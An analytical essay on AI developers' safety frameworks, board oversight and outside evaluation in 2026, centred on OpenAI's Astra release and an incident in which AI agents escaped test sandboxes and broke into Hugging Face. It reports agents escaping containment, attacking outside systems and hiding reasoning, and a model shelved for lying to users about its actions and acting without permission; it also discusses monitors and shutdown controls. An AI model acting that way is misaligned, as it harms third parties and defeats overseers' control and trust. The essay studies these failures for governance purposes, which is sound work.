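Until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy listed cyber operations as something to investigate but set no formal level of hacking skill that would trigger safeguards. Anthropic still kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale that April because of what it could do. A developer can evidently hold back a model without a cyber threshold, but it must then decide anew each time, when the model could already be earning revenue.

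Google's 2025 framework defines a critical level at which a model helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. Google also sets earlier "alert thresholds". According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a side-by-side comparison from 2025, a model that reaches one triggers a response plan, which Google's governance bodies review and approve. The early alert gives Google time to build safeguards. But requiring an approved plan is weaker than requiring a stop, because the plan could be almost anything.

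Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has a weaker framework. Its 2025 text focuses on how customers are likely to use a model and names no level of hacking skill that would stop a release, so Cohere has made almost no commitment on cyber capability that it could break.

OpenAI announced in August that it would change its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports the company's view that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and it does not appear to have published the rewrite by the third week of November. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes an October revision to the Model Spec, a separate document about how models should behave.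 The newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on November 10 did not include a new framework, and a November 18 post describes new procedures without replacing the old text. The April 2025 version is therefore still the one to hold OpenAI to.

### Astra on its way to market

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and published that conclusion the next day. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. On August 18, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra jobs on hold and was moving safety and alignment research to the secured systems first.

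In the same August 18 post, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, after adding new safeguards, it cleared Astra for release under that same framework, which it thought insufficient for what was coming.

The September 1 announcement both rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards adequate. If a developer gives a model the highest rating only once the safeguards are ready, the rule about halting development never takes effect. There is no sign that OpenAI held back the rating to avoid a halt, and it had begun treating Astra as possibly Critical 25 days earlier. But a less scrupulous developer could avoid one by saying only that it cannot rule out that its model is Critical until the safeguards are ready.

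The safeguards changed what customers got. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. Filters and account monitoring had to catch the rest. OpenAI also applied tighter limits to accounts it considered risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

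OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got access first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work.

Two months later, on November 5, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, which also has a Critical rating, to selected Daybreak Red customers. Shao reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI had locked the most dangerous abilities in the Critical model it sold to the general public, but unlocked many of them in GPT-6 Cyber for vetted customers.

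The threshold delayed Astra, though some of the delay might have happened anyway because OpenAI was already repairing its systems after the attack on Hugging Face. No public evidence suggests that the threshold kept any model off the market permanently. It mainly determined who could buy which abilities and under what monitoring.

This is not necessarily a failure, because OpenAI promised only to release Critical models with adequate safeguards, not to keep them from the public. A model that can attack browsers may be safe enough to sell if it refuses to do so for strangers. Outsiders most need to know whether the safeguards were adequate, but the framework contains no number they can use to check.

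### Skill is easier to rate than behaviour

GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Astra has a higher rating, but it stayed in scope in OpenAI's honeypot test, where Sol often did not. If the honeypot result holds elsewhere, OpenAI's ratings rank the two models in the wrong order for the risk of unprompted intrusions.

The chance that an agent breaks into a third party's systems is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. In a hypothetical example, a very skilled model tries once in 10,000 tasks and succeeds in half of its attempts, while a less skilled model tries once in 100 tasks and succeeds in a tenth of its attempts. Over the same number of tasks, the less skilled model would cause 20 times as many intrusions, but a threshold based on skill would restrict the more skilled model more tightly.

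Developers can reasonably reply that propensity is much harder to measure than capability. The UK AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking of Sol and Astra in its simulated supply-chain attacks, and models may behave better than usual when they suspect they are being tested. Capability at least sets an upper limit on the danger, since a model that cannot break into a system won't do so however badly it behaves. Capability also matters more than propensity when a criminal is giving the instructions.

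OpenAI has partly accepted the criticism. It now says that a Critical model needs protection against both human misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already credited OpenAI with giving more prominence to misalignment during internal use, but called the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. The critique also said that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

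OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its poor behaviour, the clearest case of a developer dropping a release in 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview about the model with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was sometimes dishonest with users about what it had done. It would also continue without permission and reach for outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Its predecessor had cleared the Critical threshold with safeguards, so hacking skill alone would probably not have kept GPT-6.1 off the market.

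That result should encourage anyone who wants a propensity threshold. But OpenAI has not said in advance what rate of dishonesty or overreach is too high, so it remains free to accept a slightly worse model next time. The decision, which Sam Altman described as part of the normal course of business, also didn't test whether OpenAI would hold back a badly behaved model that customers liked.

### The blind spot before release

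Most of the known intrusions of 2026 came from models in training or under test. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls internal use an "enormous blind spot" in AI policy. The White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before release, but developers use their most advanced models internally well before then, with nobody outside watching. Toner points out that no existing policy would have required OpenAI to tell the public, or even a government body, about the attack on Hugging Face.

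OpenAI's framework has the same gap for models rated High, as Sol was. It requires safeguards before deployment but not during development. A Critical rating would have required safeguards during development, but no OpenAI model had that rating in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with the law, also deals mainly with external deployment and covers internal use only in some cases.

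A more basic problem with relying on thresholds during development is that developers learn how dangerous a model is by testing it, so they understand it least when the tests begin. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. According to a summary of chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

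Toner's immediate remedy is for developers to run their pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on their best internal model. Outsiders would learn much more about what developers have. But this alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents broke out during this kind of test, and more frequent testing with the same containment would create more chances for an escape. Her proposal makes sense only with stronger sandboxes, which is perhaps why she also looks to laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where the required protection rises with the risk of the material.

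Developers can reply that they have since changed their rules for internal work. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. This is a fairly precise threshold for training. OpenAI also added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI explained that by November, a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from there to customers.

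OpenAI has also built a system, Control Room, to enforce some of this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it checks whether each research job still has permission to use a model. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, and if Control Room breaks down, all the jobs stop. This addresses the failed automatic shutdown of September 20. It doesn't shorten the time staff take to decide whether an alert is serious, which caused most of OpenAI's delay in June and July.

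### When a rival goes first

Some frameworks let a developer relax its standards if a competitor does. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a new provision that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could apply even to a model with a "critical risk", and that OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. The two policies are hard to compare because OpenAI rated models with their safeguards in place under the older one, but the newer one clearly gives the company more discretion.

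OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would publicly announce any adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released Astra, so nobody has seen how these conditions would work under pressure.

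The argument for such clauses is reasonable for misuse. If criminals can already get an equally capable model elsewhere, holding back a second one protects few people and loses its developer customers. In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument about competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. Six months earlier, METR's comparison had listed a commitment to halt when safeguards weren't ready as a common element.

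But the argument does not apply to intrusions by a developer's own agents. If a rival trains its models carelessly, that adds to the risk Hugging Face faces from OpenAI's training rather than reducing it. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance per year of causing a serious intrusion, the chance that at least one of them does is 19 percent, nearly twice the risk from one developer alone. A clause about rivals should therefore apply only to what a developer sells, not to how it contains its own experiments.

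Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across developers. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, ten successive releases can raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level without any developer breaking its rule.

### Developers grade their own models

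The developer defines the threshold, builds the tests, reads the results and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it loses money if it decides they are not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if OpenAI is right, outsiders had no independent way to find out who was assessing these risks.

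Astra's rating is some evidence that developers can assess their own models honestly. OpenAI gave its flagship the worst possible score, though the evidence left some room for argument, and announced its suspicion within a day. But the rating did the company little harm once it had decided that it could sell a Critical model. It is harder for a developer to rate a model honestly when doing so would delay the launch by six months.

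OpenAI also points to outside checks on its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four independent evaluators access to internal models and records. The evaluators don't decide what OpenAI releases.

Independent reviewers have given the written frameworks poor marks. Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at the non-profit SaferAI at the time, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

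The frameworks are weakest in areas closely related to the problems of 2026. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because their frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Plans for a loss of control over a model were also badly underdeveloped, and tended to describe research that the company hoped to do. The reviewers also object to phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, because a developer can comply by considering a pause only briefly.

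These scores need careful reading because the reviewers took their standard from a framework that SaferAI's own researchers had proposed, and a young industry was bound to compare poorly with aviation. They scored whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. The review appeared in December 2025, before most of the changes described here. A high score for a written policy is evidently weak protection, since two months later the highest scorer withdrew its promise to pause, and its models went on to break into several organisations.

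### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's proposal of September 28 would require a developer to document why it is safe to continue training before doing so, whereas under a threshold, training continues unless tests show that the model is dangerous. The documentation would ideally be a full safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

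The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. But in his view the public expects a guarantee that training won't interfere with other people's systems, and if that guarantee is hard to give, "that is a you (lab) problem".

OpenAI's guidelines have three parts. The technical part covers how the developer checks its training tasks and graders, how it measures alignment, and how it contains and monitors the model. Under the operational part, staff should write down in advance how things might go wrong and record any dissent. This part also requires named approvals, the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version, and escalation as incidents become more severe. The last part covers incident investigations, including how to trace causes and what to publish afterwards.

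Much of this seems to have been missing in July. A safety case for the July 7 restart would have required someone to explain why the sandbox would hold this time, after the failures of May and June, and to sign that explanation, though it might still have been wrong.

Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that a safety case can use: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that the developer's controls would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. OpenAI gave up the first argument when it rated Astra Critical. The second is getting harder to make, because the monitors depend on written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's did. The case therefore depends increasingly on the third, for which the evidence is the least settled.

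thezvi thinks that full use of the guidelines would put OpenAI miles ahead of where it was, but would still not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an incident as soon as a model tries something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right. Blocked attempts are much more common than successful ones, so a developer that counts them learns about a bad tendency sooner, and at nobody else's expense.

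OpenAI quickly put the proposal into practice. By the second week of November, according to Raj, it required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case. An individual researcher can't easily ignore this requirement, but it does nothing to improve the quality of the cases, and people inside the company approve them. In the guidelines that thezvi describes, a run is approved by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, two of whom are responsible for the research that a refusal would delay.

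## Board oversight and company structure

A company's directors can overrule its chief executive, which no safety team or internal reviewer can do. They can refuse to approve a release, demand reports that managers would prefer not to write, and replace the managers. They also have less at stake in any one project than a research lead, who delays his own work if he refuses to approve a training run. However, directors usually know only what managers tell them.

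### The duty to monitor

Delaware law requires the directors of many large US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to watch for serious risks, but it rarely punishes them for failing to. The duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that got into legal trouble over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 a Delaware court wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention.

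Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable for oversight failures only if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. Even very careless oversight is not enough to make them liable.

A few claims have survived motions to dismiss. In 2019 the court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the crashes of its 737 MAX for $237.5 million. By analogy, an AI developer's board should probably have a regular way of learning when models escape the company's test environments.

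A stockholder who sued OpenAI's directors over the Hugging Face attack would have a hard time winning. OpenAI has a board committee for safety and security, so it has some kind of oversight system. The stockholder would therefore need to show that directors knew of the warnings in May, June and early July and consciously ignored them. OpenAI's published timeline shows on-call staff and responders handling those warnings, but doesn't show that any director heard of them. The poor internal reporting that contributed to the attack might therefore protect the directors in court.

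Third parties would gain little even if the claim succeeded, because stockholders in these suits act on the company's behalf to recover the company's losses. If an intrusion cost its victims $500 million and the developer $10 million, the suit would seek to recover only the $10 million. A duty of this kind therefore does little to deter harm that the developer doesn't pay for.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

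OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee initially included Sam Altman, although it was supposed to review decisions he was responsible for. OpenAI made it independent that September. The Decoder lists four members at that point: the chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

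The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised to raise money more easily. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose as well as stockholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for certain conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter's oversight was a key part of the agreements.

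Two advocacy groups that had campaigned against the reorganisation later checked those conditions one by one. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions. One of its two sponsors, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI later the same month, so this is an opponent's assessment, but it credits OpenAI with meeting several of the conditions.

The Foundation's committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not the company's, but may observe the company's board meetings. The company must provide staff and resources to the Foundation at no cost and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

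Under the most ambitious condition, directors deciding safety and security matters must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore stockholders' financial interests. A board that followed this condition should fund containment that mostly protects people outside the company, even though a board that considered only the company's finances would reject it.

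The rule removes profit from the directors' decision but leaves most of the pressure from competition in place, because they can believe that OpenAI's success is good for humanity. A director who thinks a pause would let a careless rival lead the field can vote against it without considering the share price.

The overlap between the two boards is another weakness. When the groups published their review in September, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The other directors had to supervise decisions they had helped to make. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

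OpenAI had until late October to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, which appears to meet that condition. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and went on to work on AI evaluation for the US government. He will also observe the company's board without a vote and join the committee, giving it a second member with deep technical knowledge of AI. In his government role, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

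### The committee's part in the events of 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. It had held up others by asking for more information before its final review. He did not identify the models in the testimony that the advocacy groups quote. Neither formal delay can have been a response to the summer's intrusions, which came after he testified.

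The committee's part in the Hugging Face response is much less clear. On July 24, Fortune quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's review after the attack had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any role in the decisions that led to the attack, such as restarting the evaluations on July 7.

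It is also unclear whether the committee could have blocked that restart. Under the agreements, it oversees "model development and deployment", which sounds broad enough to cover an internal test. But OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the approval right or explained what it counts as a safety decision. Kolter has described using the power to delay a release. That would not have helped in July since, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack was driven mainly by a model that the company used only internally.

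No public record seems to show what the committee did about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced the model's Critical rating and its clearance for release, but not whether the committee approved the release, asked for changes or only received a briefing. Altman and OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the committee's role in that decision, if it had one, is also unknown. The committee exists to review decisions like these, so it may well have taken part in both, but the caution could equally have come from managers.

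The committee's lack of resources is a more definite problem. Its members are part-time, and the advocacy groups found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may sound more dismissive than he meant. Still, it suggests that the committee depends on the company for technical analysis.

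The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team matters to the board because a board committee without its own staff needs someone in the company who can give it a second opinion. An analyst who reports to the head of a product team is in a worse position to do so. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable defence of the change. Warnings can pile up in a central risk team without anyone acting on them, while analysts who work beside the engineers may get problems fixed sooner.

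### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's listing went ahead on November 19. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The buyers have almost no control over the company.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty permits them to put safety ahead of profit more than it requires them to. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it, so a company whose systems Claude had broken into could not sue on those grounds.

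The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, therefore has to provide most of the oversight. The Trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Kingston, a business-ethics professor, directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

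The seven co-founders have another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders would keep this control even if they gave away 98 percent of their stock. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can control the vote, since the group decides by majority how to cast it.

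According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and has to act through the directors it elects. If the founders' three directors voted to keep him, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote to remove him. If one of the four voted to keep him, the trustees could then replace that director, but they would have to be willing to openly fight the people who built the company.

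Anthropic's trustees might also lose their power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of the company's investors could end the Trust. By thezvi's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees together can now overrule it. This check on the trustees belongs to the people the Trust is supposed to restrain, though some check is sensible because five unelected people could also make terrible decisions.

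thezvi also thinks that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The four current trustees run a global health charity and a security think tank, once ran the Federal Reserve, and study astrophysics at Harvard. Trustees like these can recognise evasive answers from a chief executive, but they would need help to judge whether a sandbox is sound. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee as well. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Little about its work is public, including what it did after Claude's intrusions.

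One episode suggests that Anthropic's structure doesn't always hold the company to its promises. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. In February 2026, the company still withdrew its promise to pause training. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or objected and failed to prevent it.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports the whole message. The promise goes further than the filing, from which thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Public stockholders could neither stop Amodei from keeping the promise nor force him to keep it.

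### Founder-controlled and ordinary companies

Other leading developers have no equivalent of the Foundation or the Trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold roughly half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google. Elon Musk controls xAI, which began as a benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, as CNBC later reported.

Founder control removes pressure from investors without replacing it with other supervision. Zuckerberg could delay a Muse model without worrying that stockholders would replace him, but he could have released it just as freely. Directors who disagreed could object or resign, but they would find it hard to outlast him because he controls his own re-election. The quality of oversight therefore depends on one person's judgement, which may be good.

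A company with one vote per share, such as Microsoft, is easier for outsiders to influence. If its directors gave up a lot of revenue for safety, an activist investor could try to replace them. Directors can usually defend a costly delay as protecting the company's long-term value, but that defence is weaker when the harm would fall on strangers rather than eventually hurt the company. Google, Meta and xAI signed September's White House accord, which includes a board committee, but the accord is voluntary.

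### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on November 17, 2023, when four directors of the charity dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. They had clear legal authority to dismiss him. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed around $13 billion, had no board seat.

Three days later, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. By the night of November 21, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. One of the three, Helen Toner, has since written about how little outsiders see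 of developers' internal models.

Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement at OpenAI are imperfect evidence that money overrides safety, although the episode is often described that way. A law firm that investigated the dismissal concluded, according to OpenAI's summary, that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Former director Helen Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. By her account, the directors lacked information they needed to do their job, including information about safety.

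The directors made the outcome more likely by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a board that would not tell them what he had done. If the board had been able to point to a documented safety failure, it might have kept more of the staff on its side, though it might still have lost. The episode shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives directors little power if the company collapses when they use it.

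### Whether staff and suppliers can overrule a board

Critics of safety charters conclude from that week that a frontier developer consists mainly of skilled people and computing power, and that its board controls neither. They argue that a charter can't stop the people from leaving, or stop the companies that supply the computing power from helping them start again elsewhere. Both groups are also likely to own shares that lose value when a board is cautious.

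Anthropic's listing shows the conflict fairly clearly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. If an employee with 100,000 shares sold 10,000 that day, a safety delay that lowered the share price by $10 would cost her $900,000 on paper. She might still support the delay, but she would have a strong financial reason to hope that someone judged it unnecessary.

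Suppliers have even more at stake. Amazon and Google, which both sell Anthropic computing power, each held shares worth over $100 billion at the offer price. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, together bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace.

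Anthropic owes this money whether or not it trains anything, so the commitments don't in themselves make a pause more expensive, but the company needs growing revenue to meet them. A short pause would not endanger the company, because the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September, plus about $79 billion from the share sale, would cover three years of payments at the coming year's rate. But the remaining $826 billion falls due later, so a board that wanted to pause for several years would need the cooperation of the company's suppliers.

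The suppliers' power also has limits. Class N stock, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners, carries no vote on most matters. A supplier that cut off computing power to punish a safety decision might break its contract and would damage its own investment. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, so it could ask another for help, although all of them would probably prefer it to keep growing.

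Employees also have motives besides money. Staff at several developers supported the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Many employees joined because of their company's stated mission, and some of them could threaten to leave if managers ignored a safety committee. OpenAI employees' threat to leave in 2023 helped Altman against the board, but a similar threat could also help a board.

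The argument is strongest when a board tries to remove a popular chief executive or stop the business for a long time. It is much weaker for the decisions that would have mattered in 2026, such as keeping an evaluation closed for another two weeks or strengthening a sandbox, because hardly anyone would resign over them. Kolter's committee obtained two formal delays, apparently without a revolt.

Gradual pressure is perhaps a more realistic danger than open defiance of the committee. OpenAI is reportedly planning a share sale for 2027 or sooner. A critic of its structure told Fortune that, if the structure lowered the company's valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. Loosening the agreement would weaken the committee.

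### What an effective committee would need

A committee would need authority over training and internal use before it could prevent intrusions. It could approve the conditions under which staff may run powerful models with safeguards off. Switching off safeguards is a human decision, as Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026), points out. The committee could also require its consent for any restart after a loss of containment. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed the committee's consent before resuming cyber evaluations on July 7. Part-time directors can't approve every job at a company that runs tens of thousands of agents, and they shouldn't try.

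The request would have helped only if the committee could judge it. Managers would have accurately described the faults they had repaired, but a director also needed to ask whether the agents were still finding other ways out of the sandbox. That takes someone who can read the agents' records and test the sandbox. So the committee needs technical staff whom it hires, pays and can protect from dismissal. A few might be enough if they had the same access as the company's own investigators.

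Incident reports should reach those staff directly. If every serious containment alert had gone to them as well as to the on-call team, they would have heard on June 27 that agents were using a message board to move through OpenAI's network. Two people who report to different bosses are less likely to dismiss the same alert for the same reason. False alarms would waste some of their time, and managers might resent being second-guessed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralise incident response, which should make this easier to arrange. Direct reporting would also help enforce the Caremark duty, because directors who had received a warning could not later say that nobody told them.

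The committee should publish its decisions. OpenAI could include them in its yearly report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to use that report to say when the committee delayed a model and why. Rivals and lawyers looking for evidence would read the decisions, which might make members less frank. But the committee could wait a few months before publishing and leave out the security details. The date, the model, the decision and any dissent would be enough to show whether the committee had ever refused something managers wanted.

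## Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

Outside evaluators can tell directors and the public what a company's managers might leave out. They mainly raise the chance that someone discovers an intrusion and traces it to the developer. Liability raises the share of the harm that the developer pays for. A rule that binds every developer reduces what each one gains by continuing to train and deploy models that can attack outside systems while others stop.

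Discovery matters most when the victim hasn't noticed anything. In the earlier example, hiding an intrusion was cheaper for the developer than announcing it as long as the chance of exposure was below 25 percent. If evaluators who could read the agents' records raised that chance from 10 to 40 percent, announcing it would become cheaper, even though the developer would owe the victim no more than before.

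### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows what outside scrutiny a developer may allow when no law requires any. On July 29, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six concerned the models, their instructions, and what the agents did, thought, hid and shared. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour.

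The original plan was for two days on site. During their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the data was incomplete, and on a third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it could have refused, which would have made the public account of the attack much less reliable.

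The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The agreed scope left out most of what would show whether OpenAI had been careless. The researchers were not to assess its safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs, and the escapes in May happened before the period they could examine. They also had no mandate to find out whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, so any other victims could learn nothing from the inquiry.

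OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty, and they had to paraphrase others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. But the agreement allowed the researchers to describe these conditions, so readers know about them.

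### What became of employee-level access

In his September essay, Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations over terms, who said that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

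By the middle of October, Anthropic had given METR most of what Amodei had proposed. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

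METR is the only evaluator with terms this good. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is on the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR has similar access but lacks the inspectors' authority. A bank can't send its inspectors away, and their agency can penalise it. METR can publish its findings but can't order Anthropic to stop a training run.

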